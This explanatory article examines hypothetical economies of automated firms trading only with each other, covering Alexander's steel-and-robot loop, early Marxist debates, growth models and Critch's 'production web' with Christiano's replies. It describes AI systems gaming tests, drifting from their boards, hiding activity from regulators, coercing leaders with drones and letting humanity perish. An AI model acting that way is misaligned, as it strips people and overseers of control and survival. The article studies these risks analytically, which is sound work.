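# Self-sustaining economies of automated firms trading with each other

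## What a self-sustaining automated economy would be

A self-sustaining automated economy is a hypothetical economy in which companies run by AI supply one another with everything they need to keep producing, and no longer depend on people as workers, customers or lenders. Both economists and AI safety researchers have written about it. The safety researchers are interested in it because the economy as a whole could stop serving people even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Some of the parts already exist, including payment systems that let software pay other software.

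### Where people enter a supply chain

*Ascended Economy?*, an essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The battery's inventor hopes to improve the human race, the workers have families to feed, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A parent buys one of the cars to drive a child to soccer practice. Counting the suppliers who mine the lithium, refine the nickel and build the factory's machines, people are involved at nearly every step.

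People keep the battery supply chain tied to their interests through five roles, the *human links*. As workers, they make the cells and haul the ore, and they can strike or quit. As customers, they determine whether the battery is worth making by choosing whether to buy it. As savers, they put part of their income into banks and pension funds, from which the battery maker raises money for its next plant. As owners, they hold the shares, collect the profits and can replace the management. One person's pension may make them both a saver, who supplies new money, and an owner, who has a claim on what the company already has. Finally, people make the rules. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that voluntary trade presupposes property and contract law, and that companies are themselves created by corporate law.

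Alexander then removes the people from the example. An algorithm that evolves battery designs replaces the inventor, robots replace the workers, and a business-running AI replaces the chief executive. Each replacement is a sound decision for a company seeking profit. The company is now an *automated firm*, meaning one in which AI and machines do the work and make the business decisions, whoever owns it. At this point it still has human shareholders and sells to parents with cars. Next, an algorithm-run investment fund buys the shares, algorithm-run banks do the lending, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between plants. Alexander labels all this as speculation, and the battery company is an illustration that is not based on industry data.

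The software acting as chief executive would be an *AI agent*, a system that pursues a task over many steps and can take actions such as ordering, paying or negotiating. Hadfield and Koh give the example of an agent told to take $100,000 and make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. They also cite a five-stage scale that OpenAI has used for AI progress, in which agents are stage three and AI that can do the work of an entire organisation is stage five.

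An economy's links to people as workers, customers and savers can break separately. A factory without workers, for example, may still serve its customers well. But the links also depend on one another, mainly through wages. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts the *labour share*, the part of national income paid to workers, at around 60% in the United States for over a century, and consumer spending at around 70% of GDP. It argues that people have money to spend mainly because their work is worth paying for. If the labour share collapses and nothing replaces the lost wages, people also have less influence as customers. They have less to save too, which is why *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) asks when automation could fund its own expansion without savings from wages.

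*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) suggests that firms owned by other firms, or effectively by nobody, could outgrow firms that pay out profits to households, because they would have more left to reinvest. This could weaken ownership as a link between the automated economy and households, even though it seems the link most likely to last, since somebody has to own the machines.

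### Firms that sell to firms

Most of the battery maker's suppliers never sell to households, which is normal. A refinery buys ore, the cell plant buys metal, and a carmaker buys cells. Economists use the term *intermediate demand* for purchases of inputs that a business uses up in making something else. *Final demand* is buying for use or investment, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics defines it to include sales to households and government, exports, and capital investment.

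Firms already trade with each other on an enormous scale, but this doesn't by itself show that they have stopped serving people. GDP leaves out intermediate purchases, while gross output, as the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Output by Industry* (2025) defines it, includes an industry's sales to other industries as well as to final buyers. Gross output for US private industries ran at an annual rate of about $50 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Gross Output by Industry* (2026). Farms still feed people, though intermediate inputs equaled 60.7% of the value of US agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting output in 2025, and the share has stayed between 53% and 63% since 1997, according to DBnomics' *Shares of Gross Output by Industry*.

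A large volume of trade between businesses is therefore no warning sign. The scenario requires chains of sales that no longer end with people, and official categories are of limited help in detecting this because final demand includes investment. If an automated mine buys a digging robot from an automated robot maker, statisticians record the purchase as final demand, even if all the ore goes into building more robots. GDP could therefore grow while nobody consumed anything. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* similarly argues that in an economy without human incomes, demand would shrink to roughly what firms invest.

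A little algebra makes the condition exact. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, takes up a model by the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich and applies it to an economy with no human in production or management. For each good $i$, the amount left over for consumers is

$$x_i = \text{Endow}_i + \sum_k z_k\,(\text{Out}_{k,i} - \text{In}_{k,i})$$

Here $\text{Endow}_i$ is the amount of good $i$ that nature supplies, $z_k$ is the rate at which production process $k$ runs, and $\text{Out}_{k,i}$ and $\text{In}_{k,i}$ are the amounts of good $i$ that the process makes and uses up when it runs at a rate of one. The leftover $x_i$ cannot be negative, because production cannot use more than there is. When the leftover is zero, McAllester calls the good internal; the example is engines that go into cars and are never sold in shops.

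A *self-sustaining loop* is a set of firms that supply one another with everything they need to keep producing, without sales to people. The model's constraints allow this case, in which every good is internal. People enter the model only through the goal McAllester sets for the economy, which is to maximise consumption weighted by market price. Purchases then work like votes, and McAllester concedes that the rich get more votes.

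McAllester's objective gives internal goods a price of zero because consumers do not bid for them. If every good were internal, every price would be zero and no small change in production would register as an improvement, so the closed loop would pass the model's test for an optimum even though it sold nothing to consumers. McAllester does not discuss that case, but warns that the test is only local and can miss the gain from selling an internal good to people.

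An economy can approach a complete loop by degrees. *Decoupling* is a lasting fall in the share of economic activity that people consume, own or direct. A largely decoupled economy could still have shops selling goods to people.

### How obedient parts can make a bad whole

Much AI safety work is about *single-system alignment*, which means getting one AI system to do what the person or firm it works for wants. A small example shows why that may not be enough.

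Suppose ten companies sell the software that controls battery packs. AI agents write it, and engineers at each company take a week to read every change before release. One company drops this review, ships its updates the same day, and wins orders. The other nine would lose customers if they kept their reviewers, so they drop the review too. Every agent has done what its company asked, and every company has made a reasonable choice given what its rivals were doing. But this leaves all ten with a risk no owner wanted, because nobody there now knows the software well enough to spot a fault they share.

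Parts of this are already visible. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) describes a team at the security company StrongDM with the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans". The team adopted the rule as an experiment, and McCarthy does not mention pressure from rivals. The team still checked the software. When the agents learned to cheat on simple tests, the team wrote scenarios of what a user should be able to do, often kept them outside the code, and had AI judge the results. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that dropping human review disrupts how regulators assign responsibility for software, so the practice affects people as rule-makers as well as workers.

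StrongDM is only one company, but *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Of those surveyed, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution, but they do suggest that the temptation in the example is real.

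In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model firms that weigh the cost of checking their agents' work against the damages they would have to pay if something went wrong. When others bear most of the damage, spending on checks falls towards the minimum. Using AI to check AI helps less than it seems to, because similar systems tend to miss the same faults. These results are theoretical. In the same model, firms check more when they are made liable for the damage.

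*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) analyzes the same kind of trap for layoffs. Suppose a worker costs 100 and the AI replacement costs 30, so a firm saves 70. The worker recovers 30% of the lost income from a new job or benefits, and used to spend half of any income on the industry's products. The worker's income therefore falls by 70, and the industry loses half of that, 35, in sales. With ten equal firms, the one that replaced the worker bears only 3.5 of that loss.

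Each further task is harder to automate than the one before. A firm deciding alone stops when the extra difficulty costs it 66.5, while the ten firms deciding together would stop at 35. Competing firms therefore automate 1.9 times as many tasks as would be best for their joint profits, provided neither choice reaches full automation. These figures are the paper's illustrations, not estimates of any real industry. Every firm does best by going ahead even though it can foresee the damage. A monopolist would stop sooner because it would bear the full damage of 35 itself.

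Layoffs hurt these firms because they still need human customers. If orders from other automated firms replaced the lost sales, layoffs would no longer reduce the firms' revenue, and one of the forces that might reverse the process would be gone.

Researchers use the term *multipolar scenario* for a future with many powerful AI systems or AI-run organisations, none of them in overall control. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes one such scenario, a "self-sustaining fully mechanized economy" for which no single human decision-maker would be responsible. In the production web, a later scenario that develops this idea, fast automated firms come to prefer one another as trading partners.

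### Takeovers, unemployment and bubbles

A self-sustaining automated economy could grow over decades out of ordinary contracts. It would not require the events in the usual story of an AI takeover, where a system with its own goals deceives its makers and seizes power, often suddenly. Looking for a disobedient machine to switch off would not help, because the economy might not contain one.

The line between a self-sustaining automated economy and AI that fails to do what people want is blurry in places. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which software divides each machine's output between consumer goods and new machines. A few machines have a small error that favours new machines. If buyers can read the software perfectly, the faulty machines sell for less and die out. If buyers see only a noisy measure of performance, a tiny error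 nearly always escapes notice and compounds with every generation. The only stable outcome is then that machines make only machines and human consumption falls to zero. No machine plots anything, but the process starts with machines that do not quite do what people want, so the model does not prove that perfectly obedient systems would reach the same outcome.

Mass unemployment is also different from decoupling. People could lose every job and still own the machines, vote on the rules and order what they like. McAllester's economy, for example, has no human workers and exists to fill human orders. Catalini and colleagues describe a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which labour's share of GDP goes to zero because everything else grows so much, while total wages end up no lower than before. Such a change would be an upheaval and might make decoupling easier, but it would not be decoupling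 as long as people still owned, directed and consumed what the machines made.

In a self-sustaining automated economy, firms would deliver steel, robots would work, and each round of output would supply the next. The loop would not depend on investors' confidence in future income, as a financial bubble does. A bubble can look like a closed loop on paper, with companies booking large sales to one another and share prices climbing, but investors stop providing money when they no longer believe the income will arrive.

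One question is whether a loop of automated firms could form and last, since it would have to cover energy, chips, mining, repairs and contract enforcement without leaving a gap that only people can fill. Another is what people would see first if such a loop were forming, since firms have always traded mostly with other firms.

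## Two imagined economies without consumers: coal and iron (1905), steel and robots (2016)

More than a century ago, economists were already arguing about whether an economy could run without consumers, though they imagined one of coal and iron rather than robots. The argument began with Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky (1865–1919), whom Western economists know mainly for his theory of business cycles. In *Place of Labor and Labor Theory in Tugan-Baranovsky's Theoretical System*, Nenovsky (2009) counts him among a group of Russian and Ukrainian economists who were influential well beyond Russia. In *Theoretical Foundations of Marxism* (1905), Tugan-Baranovsky asked what would happen if machines replaced every worker except one.

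### One worker runs the machines

In the thought experiment, the last worker runs all the machinery, making new machines and consumer goods for the factories' owners. Everything still sells without a working class, because the owners and their factories buy it. When the owners decide to live more frugally, some consumer-goods plants close and the economy makes more machines instead. It uses coal and iron to produce more coal and iron, and each year's larger output uses up the previous year's, until the minerals run out. Sweezy (1970) quotes the passage at length in *The Theory of Capitalist Development* and remarks that few economists have gone so far in separating production from consumption.

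Tugan-Baranovsky was answering a common explanation of economic crises, that goods pile up because workers are too poor to buy what they make. He thought this overlooked what firms spend on running machines. To illustrate his reasoning, suppose a mill pays a worker 100 a year, which the worker spends on bread and cloth. The owner then replaces the worker with a machine that costs 100 a year in coal, oil and spare parts. The baker and the weaver lose 100 in sales, the mine and the machine shop gain 100, and total sales stay the same. Total sales are also unchanged when an owner spends 100 on tools instead of dinners.

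He supported this with a diagram by Karl Marx that divides the economy into two departments. One makes means of production, such as ore, steel and machines, and the other makes consumer goods. In an economy that isn't growing, the two are in balance when

$$c_2 = v_1 + s_1$$

Here $c_2$ is what the makers of consumer goods spend on replacing worn-out machines and used-up materials, $v_1$ is wages in the machine-making department, and $s_1$ is the profit its owners spend on themselves. The equation means that the machine makers' spending on bread must equal the bakers' spending on ovens. If the machine makers buy less bread, the bakeries must shrink, but the machine makers needn't, because they can sell to each other. If all three terms fall to zero, the equation still holds, and the only department left makes machines for itself.

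Sweezy shows that an economy can grow while consumption stays flat if some workers move from making consumer goods to making machines, and machines take over their old jobs. This seems impossible at first because a growing economy needs extra terms for new investment.

Tugan-Baranovsky imagined an economy with one worker only to see whether his theory broke down at the extreme, and he called the assumption arbitrary and unreal. He maintained that no fall in consumption can leave goods unsold if investors divide new capital among industries in the right proportions. He thought crises happened because investors often get those proportions wrong, since each of them decides without knowing what the others are building.

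Some economists outside the Marxist debate held similar views. In 1898 the American economist J. B. Clark imagined owners who saved everything above a fixed amount and built "more mills that should make more mills for ever". Clark thought this would cause no glut, but called the case unreal. Frank Knight wrote in 1936 that a society could devote its entire capacity to new capital goods if people decided to save all their income.

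### Whether it could run, and whether it would have a point

Marxists of every school rejected Tugan-Baranovsky's theory, often heatedly. The American Louis Boudin called it "the veriest rot". They mixed two objections, that such an economy couldn't work and that it would be pointless. Only the first bears on whether automated firms could sustain themselves by trading with each other.

In *The Accumulation of Capital*, Luxemburg objected that Tugan-Baranovsky's growth consisted of sums on paper and could continue as long as the ink and paper lasted. She wrote that he never asked whether the diagram was a correct picture of a real economy. Sweezy adds that Marx's equations assume from the start that supply equals demand, so naturally nothing goes unsold in them. Both objections concern whether such an economy is possible, and both seem right that the diagram shows only that the idea doesn't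 contradict itself, not that real firms would behave that way.

His one piece of real-world evidence was that industrial countries' output of machines and materials was growing faster than their output of consumer goods. Luxemburg replied that this happens wherever labour becomes more productive, and would happen faster still in a socialist economy run for people's needs. Karl Kautsky, the leading Marxist theorist of the time, used the example of a shirt to argue that trade between firms still ends in a consumer good. A peasant household once grew the flax and made the linen itself, but by Kautsky's time hundreds of firms might help to make one shirt, some of them by producing the rails and steam engines that carried the cotton to port.

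Bukharin (1925), in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*, distinguished two cases that Tugan-Baranovsky had treated as one. In one of them, some of the coal and iron goes into machines for textile mills and breweries. The mills and breweries eventually produce far more cloth and beer, and if nobody can buy it, the whole chain of production collapses. Bukharin also asked where the machines' extra fuel would come from, since producing it would take more workers, who would buy consumer goods. Full automation would remove the need for those workers, but the cloth could still go unsold.

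In Bukharin's other case, coal and iron are used only to produce coal and iron. He conceded that general overproduction would be impossible in this closed circle. If iron and coal are traded only for each other, too much iron means too little coal, so both can't be in surplus at once. Bukharin was one of Tugan-Baranovsky's harshest critics, but he agreed with him that there would be no glut in this case, which is the closest to a self-sustaining loop.

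Bukharin objected that the closed circle had no purpose. He wrote that the one remaining worker might as well "spit at the ceiling all day long", since the output would make no difference to anyone's consumption. Kautsky had argued similarly in a review of Tugan-Baranovsky's earlier book, insisting that "Production is and remains production for human consumption". This is a good reason to call the coal-and-iron economy worthless, but not a reason to think it would stop.

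Kautsky also questioned whether such an economy was possible. As Mattick (1974) recounts in *Economic Crisis and Crisis Theory*, he held that only human labour creates value, so human consumption ultimately determines how far production can expand. Tugan-Baranovsky rejected the premise because he thought a machine yields a surplus just as a worker does. Their dispute depends on Marx's theory of value and has no bearing on a physical count of the tonnes that go into a machine and come out.

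Tugan-Baranovsky might have agreed with much of what his critics said about purpose. According to Nenovsky, he followed Kant in treating the human person as the supreme value. Kalecki (1971), in *Selected Essays*, reads the theory as deeply anti-capitalist. Firms exist to make a profit, so producing coal and steel is as reasonable for them as baking bread, provided it pays. On this reading, the absurdity of the coal-and-iron economy was a criticism of capitalism, not a flaw in the theory.

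Kalecki's own objection, in a 1967 essay, is harder to answer. He thought Tugan-Baranovsky had confused what may happen with what does happen, because Tugan-Baranovsky never explained why owners would keep investing enough. In Kalecki's example, with round figures, owners must invest 70 a year to keep capital of 1,000 growing by 4% while 3% wears out. If one year they are willing to invest only 60, orders for new machines fall by a seventh. Owners' spending falls in proportion, the people who made goods for them lose work, and wages fall too. Part of the equipment then stands idle, so owners don't want to invest even 60, and the economy may settle at zero growth.

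Growth without extra consumers is therefore possible in Kalecki's account, but unstable. He thought new technology could help, because the advantage it gives the newest plants is a reason to build them, but not necessarily enough to keep all the equipment busy. He wrote that owners "certainly do not invest as a class". According to *Short note on the supermultiplier* (2020), they would need a tacit pact to invest everything they don't consume.

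Automated firms might keep such a pact more easily. If every firm's software had a standing instruction to spend any surplus on new capacity, a dip in orders wouldn't start Kalecki's spiral in the same way. But somebody would have to write that instruction and prefer it to taking the profits.

### Steel and mining robots

Scott Alexander's essay on Slate Star Codex describes a battery company with no people left in it and imagines an economy where every company is like that. He calls this an "ascended economy". Its companies dig mines, lay railways and build robot factories, so it has all the usual signs of growth.

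In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom had described a similar society of economic and technological marvels with nobody to benefit. Bostrom was concerned with whether anything in it would be conscious, whereas Alexander's economy could have billions of people living beside it who have no part in it.

The smallest version of Alexander's economy has two companies, one that makes mining robots from steel and one that uses mining robots to produce steel. Each sells for money, but will also accept the other's product if the price is low enough. They could keep trading and expanding even if nobody else wanted steel or robots. Alexander says he doesn't know whether something as complicated as a real economy could form such a loop, but adds that a single loop would be enough. He also links to a small real accident in which two pricing programs pushed the price of a book on fly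 genetics above $20 million.

Alexander gives no quantities, but it is easy to add some. Suppose it takes $a$ tonnes of steel to build a robot, and producing a tonne of steel uses up $b$ robots, where $b$ can be a fraction. Both jobs take one period. If the loop has $S_t$ tonnes of steel and $R_t$ robots in period $t$, then

$$R_{t+1} = \frac{S_t}{a}, \qquad S_{t+1} = \frac{R_t}{b}$$

Steel becomes robots and robots become steel again, so two periods turn $S$ tonnes into $S/(ab)$. When the two goods are in the right proportion, each grows every period by a factor of

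$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{ab}}$$

If $a = 4$ and $b = 0.2$, making a tonne of steel uses up a fifth of a robot, which takes 0.8 tonnes of steel to replace. The loop therefore makes more steel than it uses, and it grows by 11.8% a period. A loop that starts with 100 robots and 447 tonnes of steel has 112 robots and 500 tonnes one period later. After fifty periods it is about 265 times its original size.

If the robots wear out faster, so that $b = 0.3$, making each tonne of steel uses up 1.2 tonnes of steel, and the loop shrinks by 8.7% a period.

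With the same figures, both companies gain from trading at any price between 4 and 5 tonnes of steel per robot. The robot maker needs at least 4 tonnes to replace each robot it sells, and the steel company gains only if it gives less than the 5 tonnes a robot produces before it wears out. At about 4.47 tonnes, each company earns 11.8% a period, the same as the growth rate. Neither needs money from outside customers. With $b = 0.3$, a robot produces only 3.3 tonnes, so no price works for both companies.

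Now suppose people take a fraction $c$ of the steel each period for their own use. The growth factor becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-c}{ab}}$$

In the example with $b = 0.2$, a 20% share for people brings growth to zero, and a larger share makes the loop shrink. With a 10% share, the loop still grows by 6.1% a period, but after fifty periods it is only 19 times its original size, compared with 265 times if people get no share. If two such loops competed for the same ore, the one with no share for people would soon have far more robots to mine it.

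People might do better to take less steel at first than they could. After about twelve periods, a tenth of the steel from the growing loop is more than a fifth of the steel from the stationary one. According to *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012), mathematicians have proved "turnpike theorems" showing that, over a long horizon, the best growth paths run mostly along the path of fastest expansion. An economy meant to serve people eventually might therefore look, for many years, like one that isn't meant to serve them at all, and one period's figures can't distinguish the two.

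### Many goods, and one that is missing

Real companies need thousands of inputs. The mathematician John von Neumann dealt with the general case, of which steel and robots are the simplest example, in a 1930s paper later reprinted as *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann, 1971). In his model, as in Alexander's loop, production can run in a circle, with one good helping to make another that helps to make the first. Each process uses and produces goods in fixed proportions. The problem is to find the largest growth factor that all goods can share when each period's inputs must come from the previous period's outputs. The economy expands if this factor is above one and contracts if it is below one.

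People hardly appear in von Neumann's model as consumers. Workers eat, but their food counts as an input to production, much like hay for a horse, and the owners save everything they earn. Replacing the food with electricity would not change the mathematics. HET Website's *Von Neumann System* describes how Michio Morishima later added consumption, in 1960, by giving workers wages to spend as they liked and letting owners consume part of their profits. Growth theorists have therefore accepted a closed economy without consumers as a subject of study for about ninety years. The mathematics is sound, but von Neumann had to assume unlimited natural resources, and a real version of Tugan-Baranovsky's coal and iron economy would eventually run out of coal.

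The requirement that all goods grow together also makes a real loop fragile, because one missing input can stop it unless the companies find a substitute. Suppose the steel company's machinery needs bearings, and neither company can make them. The loop has 1,000 in a warehouse and uses 10 in the first period. They would last a hundred periods if the loop stayed the same size, but it grows by 11.8% a period and needs more bearings each time, so they run out in the twenty-third. Without bearings, the steel company can't make the steel that the robots require, even if there is a surplus of everything else.

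More complicated technology needs a longer list of inputs. *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* explains that growth should fall as an economy has to produce more kinds of goods for itself, and rise as it gains more ways of producing them. Automation could have both effects. A robot that needs advanced chips adds a chip plant and all its suppliers to the list, while better engineering might allow the same robot to be made from fewer or more common parts.

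The two companies could buy their bearings from people, but then the loop wouldn't be closed, and the people who make the bearings would have some power over it. In the example, they could charge nearly a fifth of all the steel before growth stopped. They would keep that power until somebody found a cheaper way to make bearings inside the loop, and the two companies would have a strong incentive to find one.

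### Who would start one?

The arithmetic and Bukharin's concession show that a loop without consumers is consistent, but not how one would arise. Alexander himself gives reasons to doubt that one would.

Alexander starts from a world with people and no companies. The first companies have to sell to people, since there are no other buyers. The next companies can sell to companies that sell to people, and so on, so every company exists because of some human demand further along the chain. No customer is asking for a closed loop of companies that trade only with each other. A very rich person could pay to set one up, but Alexander can't see why anyone would want to.

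Alexander next argues that people should always be the "stockholders of last resort". Somebody has to put money into the first company. If that company invests in a second, and the second in a third, the chain of owners still leads back to people. He isn't sure, and asks in brackets whether this is right.

As a claim about who is entitled to the profits, it holds up surprisingly well. Imagine two companies that each own 90% of the other, with people owning the remaining 10% of both. Each company earns 100 from its business and pays out all its income. Most of the dividends go round in a circle between the two companies, but the money can only leave the circle through the human shareholders, and they end up with the whole 200. (Each company pays 1,000 in dividends, 900 to the other company and 100 to people.)

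The argument is much weaker as a claim about control. If the law lets companies vote the shares they hold in each other, people have only a tenth of the votes in this example. The programs running the companies could stop paying dividends and build robots instead. People would then have a legal claim on a growing pile of machinery and get nothing from it. A company that owned itself, if that were possible, wouldn't have stockholders of last resort.

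Alexander also considers people who deliberately create a company or charity with aims of its own, such as a philanthropist who endows an automated charity to support mathematical research. If the charity holds 0.1% of the money, he reasons, human preferences still guide the other 99.9%. But this assumes the shares stay fixed, which is safe only as long as the charity spends its money. Suppose it puts off its grants and reinvests everything at 11.8% a period, while everyone else consumes a little and their wealth grows at 6.1%. If both could keep that up, the charity would hold half of all wealth after about 131 periods.

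The main exception he allows is drift. If there are a hundred layers of suppliers between a raw-material company and the people at the end of the chain, and each layer is slightly off from what the layer below it wants, the hundredth could be very far from anything people want. His present-day example is a plan to spend millions on floating platforms halfway between New York and London, so that traders could profit from the time light takes to cross the Atlantic. He isn't sure whose needs that serves.

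A chain drifts further when its errors point the same way. A hundred one-degree turns typically add up to about ten degrees if each is randomly left or right, but to a hundred degrees if all are to the left. Customers also correct some errors, since a refinery that gets the wrong ore will find another mine. Drift is therefore most worrying where every layer has the same bias and buyers can't easily see it. The faulty machines in Ely and Szentes' model have this kind of bias, because they slightly favour making new machines over consumer goods.

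A closed loop could also form in a way that Alexander's history of the first companies doesn't rule out. He explains why companies come into existence, but a company can outlive the demand that created it. Suppose the steel company sells 20% of its output to carmakers, who sell to households, and the rest to the robot maker. If the households then lose their incomes and stop buying cars, the steel company and the robot maker are left trading only with each other, though nobody set out to create a closed loop. If they turn the spare steel into robots, the loop goes from no growth to growing 11.8% a period.

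They might not do that, which is Kalecki's problem again, because a company that has just lost a fifth of its sales might well cut production instead. Tugan-Baranovsky assumed that owners would go on investing, and Alexander's two companies already have their trading rules when his story begins. Neither writer explains why a particular company would turn away from human customers who can still pay.

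## The production web: Critch's scenario and Christiano's objections

In March 2021 the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021), which tells four versions of a story about automated firms. The firms turn away from human customers and come to trade mainly with each other because other automated firms answer faster than people do. Humanity eventually dies out, though nobody intends this. Critch, who had once worked as an algorithmic stock trader, calls this group of firms the *production web*.

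Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied at length in the comments on the post. He thought the firms in the story were failing to do what their owners wanted, which is the ordinary alignment problem. If he is right, most of the danger from a self-sustaining economy of automated firms comes from that problem, and progress on aligning single systems would remove it.

### The story, stage by stage

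The first version, 1a, begins with a new algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Several technology companies use it to build "management assistants", which read a company's accounts, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can manage their staff directly, and even settle staff conflicts, so they hand over most of their own work to it.

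The software spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces the chief executive. Companies that hold back start to fall behind, so they adopt it too.

The mostly automated firms can close deals faster, handle more of them at once and negotiate more inventive terms. They begin trading materials, real estate, construction and utilities with each other. They are joined by a new type of manufacturer that can use robots to build almost anything, given the right materials, a site, electricity and a few 3D printers to start with. Together, these firms need nothing from companies outside the web. One of them writes software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management assistants. Within a few years, most of the web's companies have replaced all their workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

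Critch's self-sustaining loop includes more industries than Alexander's loop of steel and robots. But the list is still short, and the loop relies on a manufacturer that can build almost anything. A real loop could stop because it lacked an input such as bearings or chips, but Critch rules this out by assuming that such a manufacturer exists.

The firms switch to purely digital currencies to avoid waiting for human-run banks. Regulators lose the paper trail that payments in ordinary money used to leave, and they learn little from audits. The firms sell people plentiful goods at very low prices, and board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them happy. Nobody can bring a convincing legal case either, because competition policy relies on a consumer welfare standard, which is roughly a test of whether customers are worse off, and these customers are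 getting bargains.

By the time people agree that the firms' goals are incompatible with human survival, the firms' facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms no longer have to appease anyone, so less and less of what they do benefits people. Machines don't need farmland, drinking water or oxygen, so the firms let these run out, oxygen last.

In Critch's story, people first lose their role as workers, then as rule-makers, but remain contented customers almost to the end. The story is vague about owners. The companies still have boards, but Critch never explains what happens to the dividends.

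### What changes in the other versions

Critch retells the story with different events in the middle and the same ending.

| Version | How automation starts | Payments | What governments do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management software replaces managers | Firms abandon banks for digital currencies | Auditors find no useful records |
| 1b | Coding software replaces engineers, and management software comes later | Same as 1a | Same as 1a |
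| 1c | Same as 1a | Some banks automate and keep the firms as customers | Regulators demand detailed reports, then loosen their rules to compete with other countries |
| 1d | Organisations run by software broker deals between companies | The organisations trade in a new digital currency | Officials worry, but act too slowly because the public is delighted |

Version 1c is the most interesting for anyone who hopes that regulation would be enough. In it, regulators require the firms and their banks to report what they spend, how the spending relates to their business objectives, and how those objectives will benefit society. But some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax their rules too or lose influence. When people ask their governments to shut the web down, the governments find no way to do it without a civil war against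 the firms and everyone who depends on them.

Version 1d compresses the story into about two years. A fictional company launches a digital currency and gives away software for building decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), here meaning organisations run by programs without managers. By day 150 the DAOs have deals with almost every major company. One of them builds free solar-powered houses, at first 10,000 a day with about 100,000 carpenters, and later 100,000 a day with robots. It also gives homeowners cars and yachts so they won't press for regulation. In the second year, three DAOs start covering the Earth with factories that each build five more factories a day. If none ran out of materials, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days.

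Version 1d is also the hardest to reconcile with the idea that no single system misbehaves. Its organisations choose what news people see. When they broker a deal to abolish nuclear weapons, armed drones visit some of the leaders to encourage them to agree. This is close to an ordinary AI takeover, except that several organisations carry it out.

### Competition as a control loop

Critch tells the story several times to introduce the idea of a *robust agent-agnostic process*. Such a process tends towards the same result even if someone disturbs it, and no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one person to stay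 away.

Critch thinks a process this stable probably has a control loop behind it, which corrects deviations as a thermostat does. In the production web, competition plays this role. A company that keeps its slower human managers loses business to one that doesn't, so the economy returns to its path towards automation. It doesn't matter whether companies replace managers or engineers first, or whether banks automate or firms stop using banks, as long as slower ways of working keep losing business.

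The same catastrophe can therefore be explained in two ways. One is that many companies and AI systems each contributed a little, which suggests giving all of them a strong preference for keeping people alive and in charge. The other is that the pressure to produce caused it, which suggests reducing that pressure or changing the rules under which companies deal with each other. Critch regards the two explanations as compatible and thinks both remedies are probably necessary. He also points out that some of these processes are good. For instance, regulators could compete to find better ways of controlling AI.

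Four stories by one author can't show that the ending is robust, since he chose how they all end, but they do illustrate what he means by the term. How strong the control loop is in reality depends on how quickly inefficient companies fail, which a later reviewer considered the post's weakest point. The reviewer objected that nearly all the scenarios assume a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available, whereas large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers sometimes rebel.

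### Where do the profits go?

Christiano's main objection was about ownership. Critch had loosely described each firm's objective as "maximizing production" in its industry, and Christiano asked why a firm that did what its shareholders wanted would have that objective. A well-aligned firm would also automate, join the web and produce as efficiently as it could, but it would do so to benefit its shareholders, who could spend the proceeds however they liked. Competition explains why firms produce and save a great deal, but not why the results never reach the firms' owners.

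Critch had also written that the firms' true objectives were large, opaque networks of parameters, left over from the early days of the management software. Christiano read this as a plain admission that the firms were misaligned. The ending made him more suspicious. Somebody in the story is still supplying electricity and building factories, so he asked why AI systems that work for humans don't put the same effort into food and oxygen. He also thought an honest automated chief executive who saw disaster coming would surely explain it to the board.

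The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy made much the same complaint, that the systems in the stories aren't aligned with the goals of their own users.

Critch answered by describing how the chief executive and the board stop talking to each other. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly and takes instructions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board orders it to act with fewer of them. It warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead, so it is still following instructions when it consults the board less. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards fail to agree on it, and antitrust law makes such agreements difficult.

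He also preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree. A system that makes each decision with 99.99% reliability still gets about a hundred in a million wrong. As with the drift in Alexander's supply chains, such errors matter most if they are all in the same direction.

Christiano accepted that alignment comes in degrees, but he thought the systems in the story were among the least aligned. He considered it a textbook case of misalignment for a system to keep a board happy with each decision while moving ever further from what the board wants, or to take people's property and not give it back when they ask. Later that year, on the podcast AXRP (2021), he defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what you want it to do. By that definition, an AI chief executive that can foresee its shareholders' deaths and carries on isn't aligned, even if its board approves of its decisions.

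Christiano seems to have the stronger argument here. Critch's story of the missing meetings explains why a board might know less and less about its company, but not why the company would ignore the board once the board noticed. That would require either a machine that no longer obeys, or competition so fierce that even an obedient machine couldn't help without losing out to rivals.

### How slowly pure accumulators win

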